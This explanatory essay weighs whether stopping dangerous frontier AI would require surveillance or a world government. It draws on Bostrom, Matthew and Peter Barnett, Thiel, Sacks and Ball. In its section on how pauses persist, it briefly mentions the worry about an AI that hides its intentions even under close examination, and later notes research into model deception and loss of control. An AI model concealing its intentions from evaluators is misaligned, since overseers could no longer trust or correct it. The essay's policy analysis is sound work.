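# Does stopping dangerous AI require illiberal state power, and what follows for regulation?

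## The argument and the background it needs

Some researchers, politicians and company leaders want governments to halt or slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They fear models that could cause a catastrophe, above all superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics argue that stopping dangerous AI would require mass surveillance, a world government or a police state, and that any of these would be as bad as the danger it was meant to prevent. If the critics are right, the same reasoning might also count against much milder rules.

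Both sides appeared on a panel at The New York Times's DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models. He would exempt voice models and other narrow systems, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models, Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, replied that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

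Several steps lie between a rule about a few very large computing jobs and the surveillance of a whole society.

### The argument in three premises

Written out, the reasoning behind Hodak's reply looks like this:

1. Stopping dangerous AI means stopping everyone, everywhere, for as long as the danger lasts.
2. Only extreme state power can do that.
3. Such power is unacceptable, or as bad as the danger itself.

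The conclusion is that governments should not try to stop dangerous AI. Philosophers call this a reductio, which means rejecting a proposal by showing that it leads to something unacceptable.

Advocates of a halt concede much of the first premise. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Peter Barnett (2026) holds that catastrophically dangerous AI would threaten the whole world wherever it was built, and that states will accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same. But a halt would not cover all AI. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and the public could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before.

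Whether only extreme state power could enforce such a stop is a factual question that depends largely on how developers build AI and how that is changing. That such power is unacceptable is a moral claim. Someone may hold that no danger justifies a police state or, more weakly, that a police state is as bad as the danger, in which case the verdict depends on how large the danger is. People who put the risk near zero hardly need the argument, since they would consider any burdensome restriction a mistake. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, sets that scepticism aside and suggests that sceptics ask what they would think of restraint if they changed their mind about the risk. The argument is of most interest to people who take the danger seriously, and they disagree about it too. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, describes an online debate whose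 participants all thought AI dangerous, perhaps dangerous enough to destroy the world, but could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help.

### Three conclusions, and what each one still needs

Here, a halt is a legally enforced stop to the development of AI above some level of capability. A pause is a halt intended to be temporary, and an indefinite pause has no fixed end date. Critics can aim the argument at an indefinite halt, at any halt, or at AI regulation in general.

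The critic's argument applies most naturally to an indefinite halt, but even then the critic has to add that enforcement grows more demanding with time, and that nobody will find a safe way to lift the halt before the demands become intolerable. Alexander gives the standard illustration, in which a government lets only heavily regulated companies own any computer larger than a laptop. Nobody can train a good model on a laptop today, but laptops and training methods improve every year. At some point, perhaps decades away, a laptop will be enough, and the government will have to restrict ordinary computers or give up. Alexander thinks that a total stop might still gain a few decades.

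To rule out any halt, the critic must show that a halt of two or three years would have the same faults as one of fifty. That could be true if the short halt needed the same apparatus as the long one from its first day. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it would not, because a large coalition of countries that controlled computing hardware could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building world-ending AI. The critic could also be right if short halts tend to become long ones, a worry that Matthew Barnett raised in the debate Alexander describes. Or short halts might be useless, because hardware would keep improving while development stopped, and companies might advance suddenly when the halt ended. This is a reasonable objection to a badly timed pause, though it doesn't concern illiberal state power.

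A company can also stop voluntarily. In 2026 OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks, without state coercion, after a security incident and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in a coming model, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Rodriguez explains that voluntary stops are weak because every week of delay gives rivals a chance to take customers, investors and staff, so no company wants to go first. This is the main reason people who want a stop ask for a law.

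Of the argument's conclusions, the one against regulation as such has the least support from the premises. One can reject a halt and still want binding rules, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that he proposed compulsory outside audits for models above a set amount of computing, and a government power to shut down those that pose unacceptable risks. In December, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), he still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable but asked for mandatory risk assessments, even of unreleased models.

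To use the surveillance argument against a plan like Amodei's, a critic has to connect audits to a police state. The best support for that connection comes from Peter Barnett, himself an advocate of strong restraint. He writes that governments that want high assurance need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. But he allows that rules based on legal liability or company reports may not need comprehensive monitoring of training. His claim therefore supports the surveillance argument against some kinds of regulation but not others.

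Many opponents of regulation never use the surveillance argument. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for slow service. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that many industries thrive under safety rules. They disagree about the burden of bureaucracy, and either could be right whether or not stopping dangerous AI requires a police state.

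### Training, chips and weights

A frontier model is physically a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. The developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights based on how well it does.

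A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to create it. For the top models, it grew about 1.5 billion times over fourteen years, according to figures in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Peter Barnett says a frontier model requires 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs. A training run that kept 100,000 GPUs busy for 100 days would take a single one about 27,000 years. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally put them together in large data centres that use a lot of power.

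This gives governments something they can regulate. A handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and Carlsmith notes that the supply chain depends heavily on companies such as TSMC, which makes chips in Taiwan, and ASML, a Dutch firm that builds the machines for making them. Most proposals for a halt therefore rest on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Inspectors can enforce the threshold by looking for large data centres, without searching people's homes.

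Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes only a small cluster with a few GPUs for a single copy. A company with millions of customers needs many chips because it runs many copies at once. The weights of the leading openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and anyone who has a copy can run it. Peter Barnett adds that nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone. A government that acts before anyone has trained a dangerous model has to watch a limited number of large sites. If it acts afterwards, it may have to watch every cluster large enough to run a stolen copy, and there are far more of those.

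Algorithmic progress also weakens the threshold over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Peter Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at threefold, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five, for a training run of the same length. A fixed threshold would then allow models that it once blocked. The government could lower the threshold and inspect ever smaller sites. It could also try to slow algorithmic progress through a research restriction, a legal limit on research such as work on better training methods. A halt would probably slow that work somewhat even without such a restriction, since researchers need large amounts of compute for their experiments. Carlsmith still counts the remaining uncertainty about algorithmic progress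 among the biggest facing any international halt.

### Five questions about state power

Illiberal power, for present purposes, is state power that reaches people not suspected of wrongdoing, restricts basic freedoms, or escapes courts, legislatures and time limits. Hodak's "exhaustive surveillance state" would be illiberal in every one of these ways. Real proposals are usually more mixed, and five questions help to place them:

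1. How many people does the power reach?
2. How deeply does it intrude on them?
3. Who checks it?
4. How long does it last?
5. Can officials turn it to other ends?

A power that reaches few people can still intrude on them deeply. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett and two colleagues, includes among its possible measures tracking where AI researchers are and monitoring their computers. Few people do this work, but such a power would intrude on them about as deeply as any peacetime measure does.

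The American government's first moves against particular models were nearly the opposite. In 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The request affected one company and didn't intrude on anyone's private life. Yet the White House had no specific legal authority to block a release, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* observes, so no statute defined when it could do this or how far it could go. In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw another model, Claude Fable. Prakash Narayanan, a co-host of the livestream in Shapira's *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, described such improvised regulation as "a small tyranny". The phrase is strong for the temporary loss of a commercial product, but it fits the third question well enough, because the power, though narrow, was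 poorly checked.

Duration and misuse depend more on how a law is written than on what it forbids. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, along with transparency rules and oversight by several independent bodies. Licensing, which forbids developers to train or release a model without government approval, already raises the fifth question. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that critics of the White House's plans for safety evaluations fear the Trump administration would use a licensing regime for purposes other than safety. Such a regime might give officials leverage over what AI companies let their products say, even without monitoring anyone at home.

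### The main positions

Hodak thinks that enforcing a training ban would take a surveillance state. Nora Belrose, another participant in the debate Alexander describes, expected a successful treaty to involve some level of global tyranny. Matthew Barnett made the more limited claim that a lasting halt would require a global police state. A related worry is that a public frightened of AI catastrophe may grant the government emergency powers that the government never gives back.

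On the other side, Peter Barnett argues that controlling chips can achieve most of what is needed if governments act before the hardware spreads and before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Alexander calls worry about world dictatorship "silly", arguing that ambitious treaties usually fail because nobody signs them or they do not work. Liron Shapira, who hosts the YouTube channel Doom Debates, welcomed the withdrawal of Claude Fable, though it was badly motivated and clumsily executed, because it proved that a government can stop an AI model.

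Carlsmith stands between these camps. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. He thinks an international pause of a few years is feasible, but finds the surveillance that could reliably catch secret algorithmic research "extremely scary". Amodei wants binding rules on frontier developers without a general halt. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes moving even that fast, saying that industries can regulate themselves and that rushed rules would lose the race to China, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

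## The case that a lasting halt needs a police state

Much of the reasoning behind the police-state claim comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about technology in general in which AI plays only a small part. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

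Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world moves far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, in which states can't watch their people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are involved. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

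### Easy nukes and the freedom tag

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb from it took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough. The American government might have banned nuclear physics, but some of the excluded students and professors would have guessed why, and foreign scientists would have discovered the secret themselves. The government might have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. After a few cities had been destroyed, Bostrom expects there would be paid informants, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and perhaps execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario, because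 in the pessimistic one law and order collapse altogether.

Ordinary policing fails here because it relies on deterrence. If one person in a million cannot be deterred, the state would have to catch about 8,000 people worldwide, each able to destroy a city, while they were still preparing. Bostrom sketches what this might take. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software would interpret the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world this way would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 a person a year.

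Bostrom doesn't recommend the tag. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, that is a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, but other reasons may outweigh it. He names several, including that despots could protect themselves from rebellion and that a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Some press coverage left out the condition that the hypothesis be true. Futurism, for example, reported on a talk he gave at a TED conference and presented him as arguing that mass government surveillance will be necessary.

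Bostrom also treats the race to build superintelligence as a different kind of danger from easy nukes. In such a race, a few powerful actors have incentives to take a catastrophic risk, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone less careful. Watching the public does little to reduce that risk. His remedy is global governance strong enough to bind states, and he thinks better domestic surveillance is about as likely to worsen conflicts between states as to ease them. His paper therefore supports freedom tags against dangerous AI only if individuals and small groups become able to build it.

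### Replies to Bostrom

Critics have questioned the premises even where individuals are the danger. The essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development is not certain to continue. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is moving towards easy nukes and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

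The objection about motives has limited force, because a sufficiently destructive technology needs only one willing user. The objection about continued development matters more for AI, because a halt aims to stop the development of one technology. Bostrom rejects stopping technology in general, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports giving up particularly dangerous lines of work. He would discourage research on laser isotope separation because it could make weapons-grade uranium easier to produce. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not everyone could buy a machine to do it. A limit on large training runs would similarly keep a dangerous capability from spreading, postponing the point at which only universal surveillance would be enough. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not last.

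Surveillance may also be neither necessary nor sufficient in Bostrom's own cases. Cheap vaccines or good masks might protect people from an engineered virus without the freedom tag. But Bostrom stipulates a technology that devastates civilisation by default, so anyone who expects vaccines to arrive in time is denying that the virus is a black ball. A second objection is harder to answer: a government that could see everything might still ignore the danger, or use the system mainly to stay in power. Bostrom suggests designing the system so that it runs only with the consent of several independent bodies, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

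### How a temporary pause becomes an indefinite one

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett tries to show how AI could become a technology that calls for this sort of surveillance, and he quotes the description of the freedom tag at length. He defines advanced AI as AI that can cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual work. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that laws with no fixed end date would delay it by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market.

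Governments could legislate a lasting halt openly or arrive at one by extending a shorter pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every reactor in the country. An AI pause would also be hard to lift. If the law required companies to prove a system safe, they might fail for decades, because the main worry is an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. People afraid for their jobs might lobby to keep the pause. The longer it lasted, the more politicians might fear a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, so they might keep extending it.

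Matthew Barnett also lists moratoriums that ended fairly quickly, such as the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. A commenter on the essay objected that governments would feel pressure to lift a pause once the capability had spread to the countries with the laxest rules. Barnett replied that he had called an extension of the pause somewhat plausible rather than very likely.

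His examples, however, weaken the rest of his argument. Germany closed its reactors without a police state. The United States also stopped expanding nuclear power without one, and he cites this as a case of regulation so strict that it works like a ban. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a direct reply published by AI Impacts in October 2023, builds on cases like these. Someone in 1978 who learned that the United States would build almost no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. Instead, a regulator kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable. The reply's other examples include research on deliberately altering the climate, which opposition from scientists and activists has largely prevented even though no law explicitly forbids it.

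These precedents show that ordinary institutions can hold back a valuable technology for about fifty years. Matthew Barnett's argument depends on two ways AI may differ. A country could gain far more by breaking the ban, and developing AI could become far cheaper over time, whereas a nuclear power station remains large and expensive.

### What a country gains by defecting

Matthew Barnett thinks that stopping every country from building advanced AI would probably require a world government, and that creating one might require a war against countries that refused to join. Governments broadly agree that they would benefit from a high minimum tax on capital, but any country that undercuts the others attracts their money, so tax havens survive repeated attempts to abolish them. Barnett expects countries to undercut a halt on AI in the same way, for much larger rewards. If AI can replace human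 labour, a country that builds it in effect gains an enormous new workforce, and might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

He closes the essay with Bertrand Russell as a warning. Russell, a philosopher famous for his pacifism in the First World War, argued between 1945 and 1948 for threatening Moscow with nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government. Russell later changed his mind, and the nuclear annihilation he had feared didn't happen. A commenter thought it was too early to call Russell wrong, since nuclear weapons may still spread further.

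AI Impacts replies that policymakers don't know that AI will make them rich, only that someone is telling them so, as promoters of other technologies have done before. Moving the work abroad is also harder than moving money. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it seldom reappears elsewhere. Copying a finished technology is much easier, so a ban works best before anyone has built it. The doubt about AI's promise was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now, because governments have had three more years to watch what AI does. The point about copying has held up better, and it agrees with Peter Barnett's case for acting before dangerous models exist.

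The comparison with tax havens also assumes that the defecting country benefits. A tax haven profits while harming other countries, but a country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would be among the victims, so a government that believed in the danger would have much less reason to cheat. The incentive Matthew Barnett describes is strongest for governments that doubt the danger or trust their own engineers to control it. Historically, some treaties have held up against similar temptations better than the one on taxes.

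### What falling costs do to a ban

Matthew Barnett argues that the number of people able to build advanced AI will grow until it includes almost everyone. If he is right, a halt could not rely almost entirely on agreements between governments, as it could if only large states were ever able to train such AI. He infers from Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computation that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. A figure of that size follows if the brain performs 10^15 operations a second for thirty years, or about a billion seconds. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023. Nobody then knew how to get human-level AI out of it, so the figure describes what better methods might one day allow.

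Running the resulting system could cost even less. The brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses 12 watts, which Matthew Barnett takes as proof that a small device can support human intelligence. The brain also didn't evolve to be cheap to manufacture, so he sees little reason for the cost of AI to stop falling when it reaches the brain's level.

He then supposes that an international ban raises the cost of producing computer hardware by 1,000 per cent, to eleven times its original level. Prices would have to halve about three and a half times to reverse that increase. According to the figures he used in 2023, the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, hardware progress alone would undo the ban's effect in seven to ten years.

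Better methods would shorten this a great deal. He cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. That is one and a third halvings a year, and hardware progress adds between a third and a half of a halving, so the three and a half halvings would take about two years. The nine-month figure corresponds to a 2.5-fold reduction in compute each year, slightly less than the lowest of the more recent estimates that Peter Barnett cites.

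After two years, training would only be back to its pre-ban cost. If a frontier model cost $100 million before the ban, it would cost $100 million again, and few people have that much. The police-state argument requires the price to fall much further, to perhaps $10,000, which would take about 13 more halvings, or nearly 17 in all. The table shows how long it would take to reach each price, and includes a third case in which the ban slows all progress to a quarter of its earlier speed.

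| Assumption, using the 2023 rates | Time to return to the pre-ban cost | Time to fall from $100 million before the ban to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware progress only | 7–10 years | 33–50 years |
| Hardware and algorithmic progress | about 2 years | 9–10 years |
| Both, at a quarter of the speed | about 8 years | 37–40 years |

The result depends mostly on whether progress continues at full speed under a ban designed to stop it. A commenter on the essay argued that if a ban made chips ten times more expensive, companies would sell far fewer of them and have much less reason to develop better ones. AI Impacts expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically too, as money and talent leave for other industries. Both expectations are reasonable, but neither is quantified. The hardware slowdown is also less certain, because a ban on AI training alone would leave in place the demand for computers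 for many other purposes. If progress were four times slower, governments would have nearly forty years, rather than nine or ten, before an ordinary person could afford the training, but costs would still be falling at the end of that period.

### Why stopping algorithmic progress reaches speech

To keep costs from falling, governments would have to slow progress in both hardware and algorithms. Hardware progress depends on a few chip factories, but Matthew Barnett describes algorithmic progress as coming mostly from small-scale work, such as laboratory experiments and ideas that researchers post online. To stop it, a government would have to keep people from making discoveries and sharing them. Barnett concludes that this would probably take an unprecedented global monitoring system, with police who suppress "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

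The argument leads most directly to illiberal power where it calls for a ban on sharing training methods. Data-centre inspections affect companies that have chosen to run data centres, but this ban would apply to any student who thought of such a method.

If AI Impacts is right that researchers will gradually leave the field once nobody can sell the results, a government can greatly reduce research without banning publication. It only needs to keep progress slow enough for its other controls to work. That would be enough for a temporary halt. It would help less with a permanent one, because even slow progress accumulates, and it would not stop a state from paying its own scientists to continue in secret.

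### The risk of permanent tyranny

Finally, Nora Belrose, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, feared that the global government needed to enforce a ban would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny". She calls such a tyranny an existential catastrophe in itself, a term for events that end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A tyranny over one country usually has rivals abroad, and its subjects can see that other people live differently. Under a world government, as Bostrom also observes, there might be no examples left of people living differently.

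Matthew Barnett adds that the damage could outlast the halt. Decades of communist rule left East Germany with a different political culture from West Germany, and East Germans still voted differently long after reunification. If the regime enforcing the halt were stable enough, its people might over the centuries come to see technological standstill as natural and never lift the ban, though Barnett doesn't find this particularly plausible.

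One commenter accepted for the sake of argument that an indefinite pause would require global totalitarianism. He or she denied that asking for a pause made totalitarianism much more likely, because people and states faced with that choice would almost certainly give up the pause. Matthew Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states had been enormously influential in the twentieth century. He also pointed to the long trend from small bands towards larger political units.

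His figures show that tyranny is common within countries, but they are weak evidence on whether governments that can't agree to abolish tax havens would give up their sovereignty to a world state for the sake of an AI ban. If rivalry between countries is as strong as he says, an overambitious halt seems more likely to collapse than to end in world tyranny. Collapse would be a serious failure, since a hidden project might by then be ahead of everyone else, but it isn't the failure Belrose fears. Matthew Barnett allows for this when he says that readers may take the need for a world government as evidence that an indefinite pause is infeasible, or as a measure of how bad it would be.

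A police state might not last long enough to maintain the halt, either. AI Impacts argues that any institution survives over centuries only by persuading each new generation to maintain it, and that an institution people believe in may do this better than one with more force. Both sides have very little evidence about what could last a thousand years.

### What Matthew Barnett does not claim

Matthew Barnett writes that a global police state is "plausibly" the only way to sustain an indefinite pause for more than a few decades, and admits that this depends on hard questions about how well humanity can coordinate. In discussion with AI Impacts, he allowed that steadily tightening regulation under existing institutions might maintain a fifty-year pause, and reserved more dramatic measures for a pause of something like a thousand years. These periods are much longer than the two years after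 which, by his own figures, the price would return to its level before a ban, so he can't be treating that return as the point at which a halt fails.

He said he was quite uncertain about the costs and benefits of a brief pause. He would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the evidence for that well short of what such a step would require.

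He also said that many forms of AI regulation may be desirable even if a long pause is not. He was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for deploying powerful systems, depending on the details. He expected every relevant country to regulate AI and to monitor how companies train and use it, even without a campaign by people worried about AI catastrophe. That monitoring was one of his reasons for optimism.

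## The case that fear of AI catastrophe invites permanent state power

Matthew Barnett worries about the force needed to sustain a very long halt. Other critics object even to much smaller powers. They expect governments and leading companies to use a mandate against catastrophe for their own ends and never give it up, even if enforcement required only inspectors at a few data centres.

### Fear as a route to consent

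Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, puts the argument in terms of Christian prophecy. In an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, he discussed two works of fiction, both more than a century old, in which the Antichrist, a false saviour, becomes ruler of the world. Thiel says neither author explains why people submit, beyond having the Antichrist give hypnotic speeches. He thinks there has been a better explanation since the invention of nuclear weapons. The Antichrist could talk about Armageddon all the time, and frightened people would accept a world state to survive.

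Thiel expects such a state to be totalitarian for reasons close to Bostrom's. To keep anyone from programming a dangerous AI, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". People would also have nowhere to escape to, and he compares it to an East Germany that nobody can leave. He wants people to worry about both catastrophe and tyranny, but more about tyranny, because almost nobody worries about it now.

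Thiel has returned to this theme many times. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times, he called a one-world state another type of "bad singularity", according to d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*. In four leaked lectures in San Francisco that autumn, he said the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) adds that he named Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires" who want a world government to stop science. The description fits Bostrom poorly, since he rejects a general halt to technology.

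In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", in the magazine First Things. The extracts in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) mostly concern Pope Benedict XVI and his belief that the end of time was near. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) draws out the essay's political claim that the Antichrist would be a kindly administrator who speaks of safety, ethics and global coordination, and cites AI, climate change and nuclear war to justify sweeping authority. On this account, AI safety researchers are merely naive, and they help build the treaties and regulators that a later ruler would take over.

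*EA as Antichrist*, a post about Thiel's view of effective altruism, restates the argument in secular terms. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement with many members who work on AI safety. Totalitarian governments often come to power by claiming that they need authority to protect society from something worse. One can recognise them early by looking for people who demand large sacrifices to counter a threat that isn't very big. On this reading, AI safety fits the pattern because AI won't transform the world, yet it is the only technology that still promises much growth. Without growth, people fight over a fixed stock of goods and politics becomes more autocratic.

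Much therefore depends on the size of the threat. The post quotes Thiel's guess that AI is roughly as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. Someone who expects superintelligence can accept his whole account of how totalitarian governments arise and still deny that AI safety is an example. Thiel takes the apocalyptic fears about AI seriously, but he thinks a society that gives up on growth is in even more danger.

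The history of nuclear weapons also counts against Thiel. The Hoover interview includes a clip from a 1946 film about atomic energy, whose message he sums up as "one world or none". Eighty years of nuclear fear have led to treaties and inspections, but not to a world state. AI might turn out differently. Thiel's forecast is hard to check because he dates it only to this century and doesn't say which treaties would count as steps towards a world state.

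Much of the public dispute about Thiel concerns motives. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his businesses. Thiel also questions his opponents' motives. In Nashville in autumn 2026, he said that Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV had taken up AI to make themselves popular (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*). Neither accusation bears on whether frightened people give up their freedom. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat came closer to an argument when he told Thiel that the Antichrist might be using the tools Thiel was building. Palantir received more than $322 million from government contracts in the first half of 2025, according to Reason (2025). If contracts like these can lead to a surveillance state, they can do so without an AI regulator.

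Thiel partly concedes the point about his own side. He sees the United States as the most likely source of both a one-world state and resistance to it. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* reports his reasoning that a power too weak to become the Antichrist is probably too weak to hold the Antichrist back. He also doesn't want countries to refuse all treaties. On trade, he would send negotiators who don't believe in free trade, because they will hold out for good terms. By the same logic, a country negotiating an AI treaty should send people who distrust world government.

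### Approval as a lever over speech

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026, predicted that the Democrats would try to create a federal department of AI that had to approve every frontier model. He was speaking on the All-In podcast of 7 November, four days after they won Congress (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026). "You can't get a model released unless you address their concerns," he said, and he expects those concerns to include disinformation and unwelcome opinions. He cites the pressure that officials put on social media companies during the Covid pandemic as a precedent. He thinks the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence".

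Sacks's prediction was more careful than its headline version. He gave "100%" odds to a major Democratic push for AI legislation, which is much more likely than a censorship state, and he declined to endorse a co-host's scenario in which only the government could use the tools.

Licensing AI could plausibly lead to censorship. Officials who can delay a product worth billions don't need a censorship law, because the company has every reason to guess what they want. Officials have already applied this kind of pressure to social media. In September 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told a congressional committee that the Biden administration's pressure over content had been "unacceptable and wrong". Those officials had no power to license social media, so leaving AI unlicensed wouldn't remove the danger. But licensing would make the pressure harder to resist, and critics of the Trump administration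 also fear that licensing power would be misused.

Sacks's forecast of surveillance has less support. Officials can examine and approve a model without reading anyone's conversations. To watch its users, they would need a further power, such as the power to order companies to hand over chat records, and a department of AI could exist without it. If Congress ever creates the department, its decisions will test the rest of his forecast. If officials refuse to approve models because of hacking or biological weapons, that would count against Sacks, while demands about political content would count in his favour. Trump can veto the bill, so the test may be years away.

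### Who may do the research under a ban

Dean Ball's objections, the most developed of these, concern who would be allowed to build AI. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser.

He was responding to the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 32,000 people soon signed the statement, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

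Ball called the statement counterproductive. He argued that unless the whole world co-ordinated, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. If the world did co-ordinate, the result would be a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which he thought would be worse.

Scott Alexander replied that people can agree on a goal first and work out the plans later. He also asked why even the arrangement Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, said people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said a race and an all-powerful world body were not the only two choices. He objected that Ball was treating opposition to the race as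 support for the world body.

Ball then narrowed his complaint. He would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he objected to the condition "until proven safe" because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. This puzzled Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who assumed that the condition was there to win over people like Ball. A participant writing as Simeon replied that societies already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. He wanted developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things.

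Ball explained why the condition matters in a debate with Tegmark the following month (transcript in Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). He argued that someone has to build a superintelligence, or at least large parts of it, in a confined setting to learn whether it is safe. A ban would forbid this, so the government would have to make an exception for an approved group. That group would then have a monopoly or, if several countries ran it, become "a global governmental cartel of some kind". Ball thinks this could itself be dangerous, and he doubts that countries would co-operate well enough to bring it about.

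If researchers can learn most of what they need from weaker models, the exception can wait. They already study existing models for deception and loss of control, though nobody knows how far the results will apply to much more capable ones. The exception also doesn't have to go to one group. Tegmark mentioned the biosafety rules under which scientists may study the most dangerous pathogens only in special laboratories, and several laboratories can meet such a standard. Comparable rules for AI might leave a few competing projects, and only a few companies are at the frontier now, even without a ban. To answer Alexander's question, Ball would have to show that power would be more concentrated with the ban than without it.

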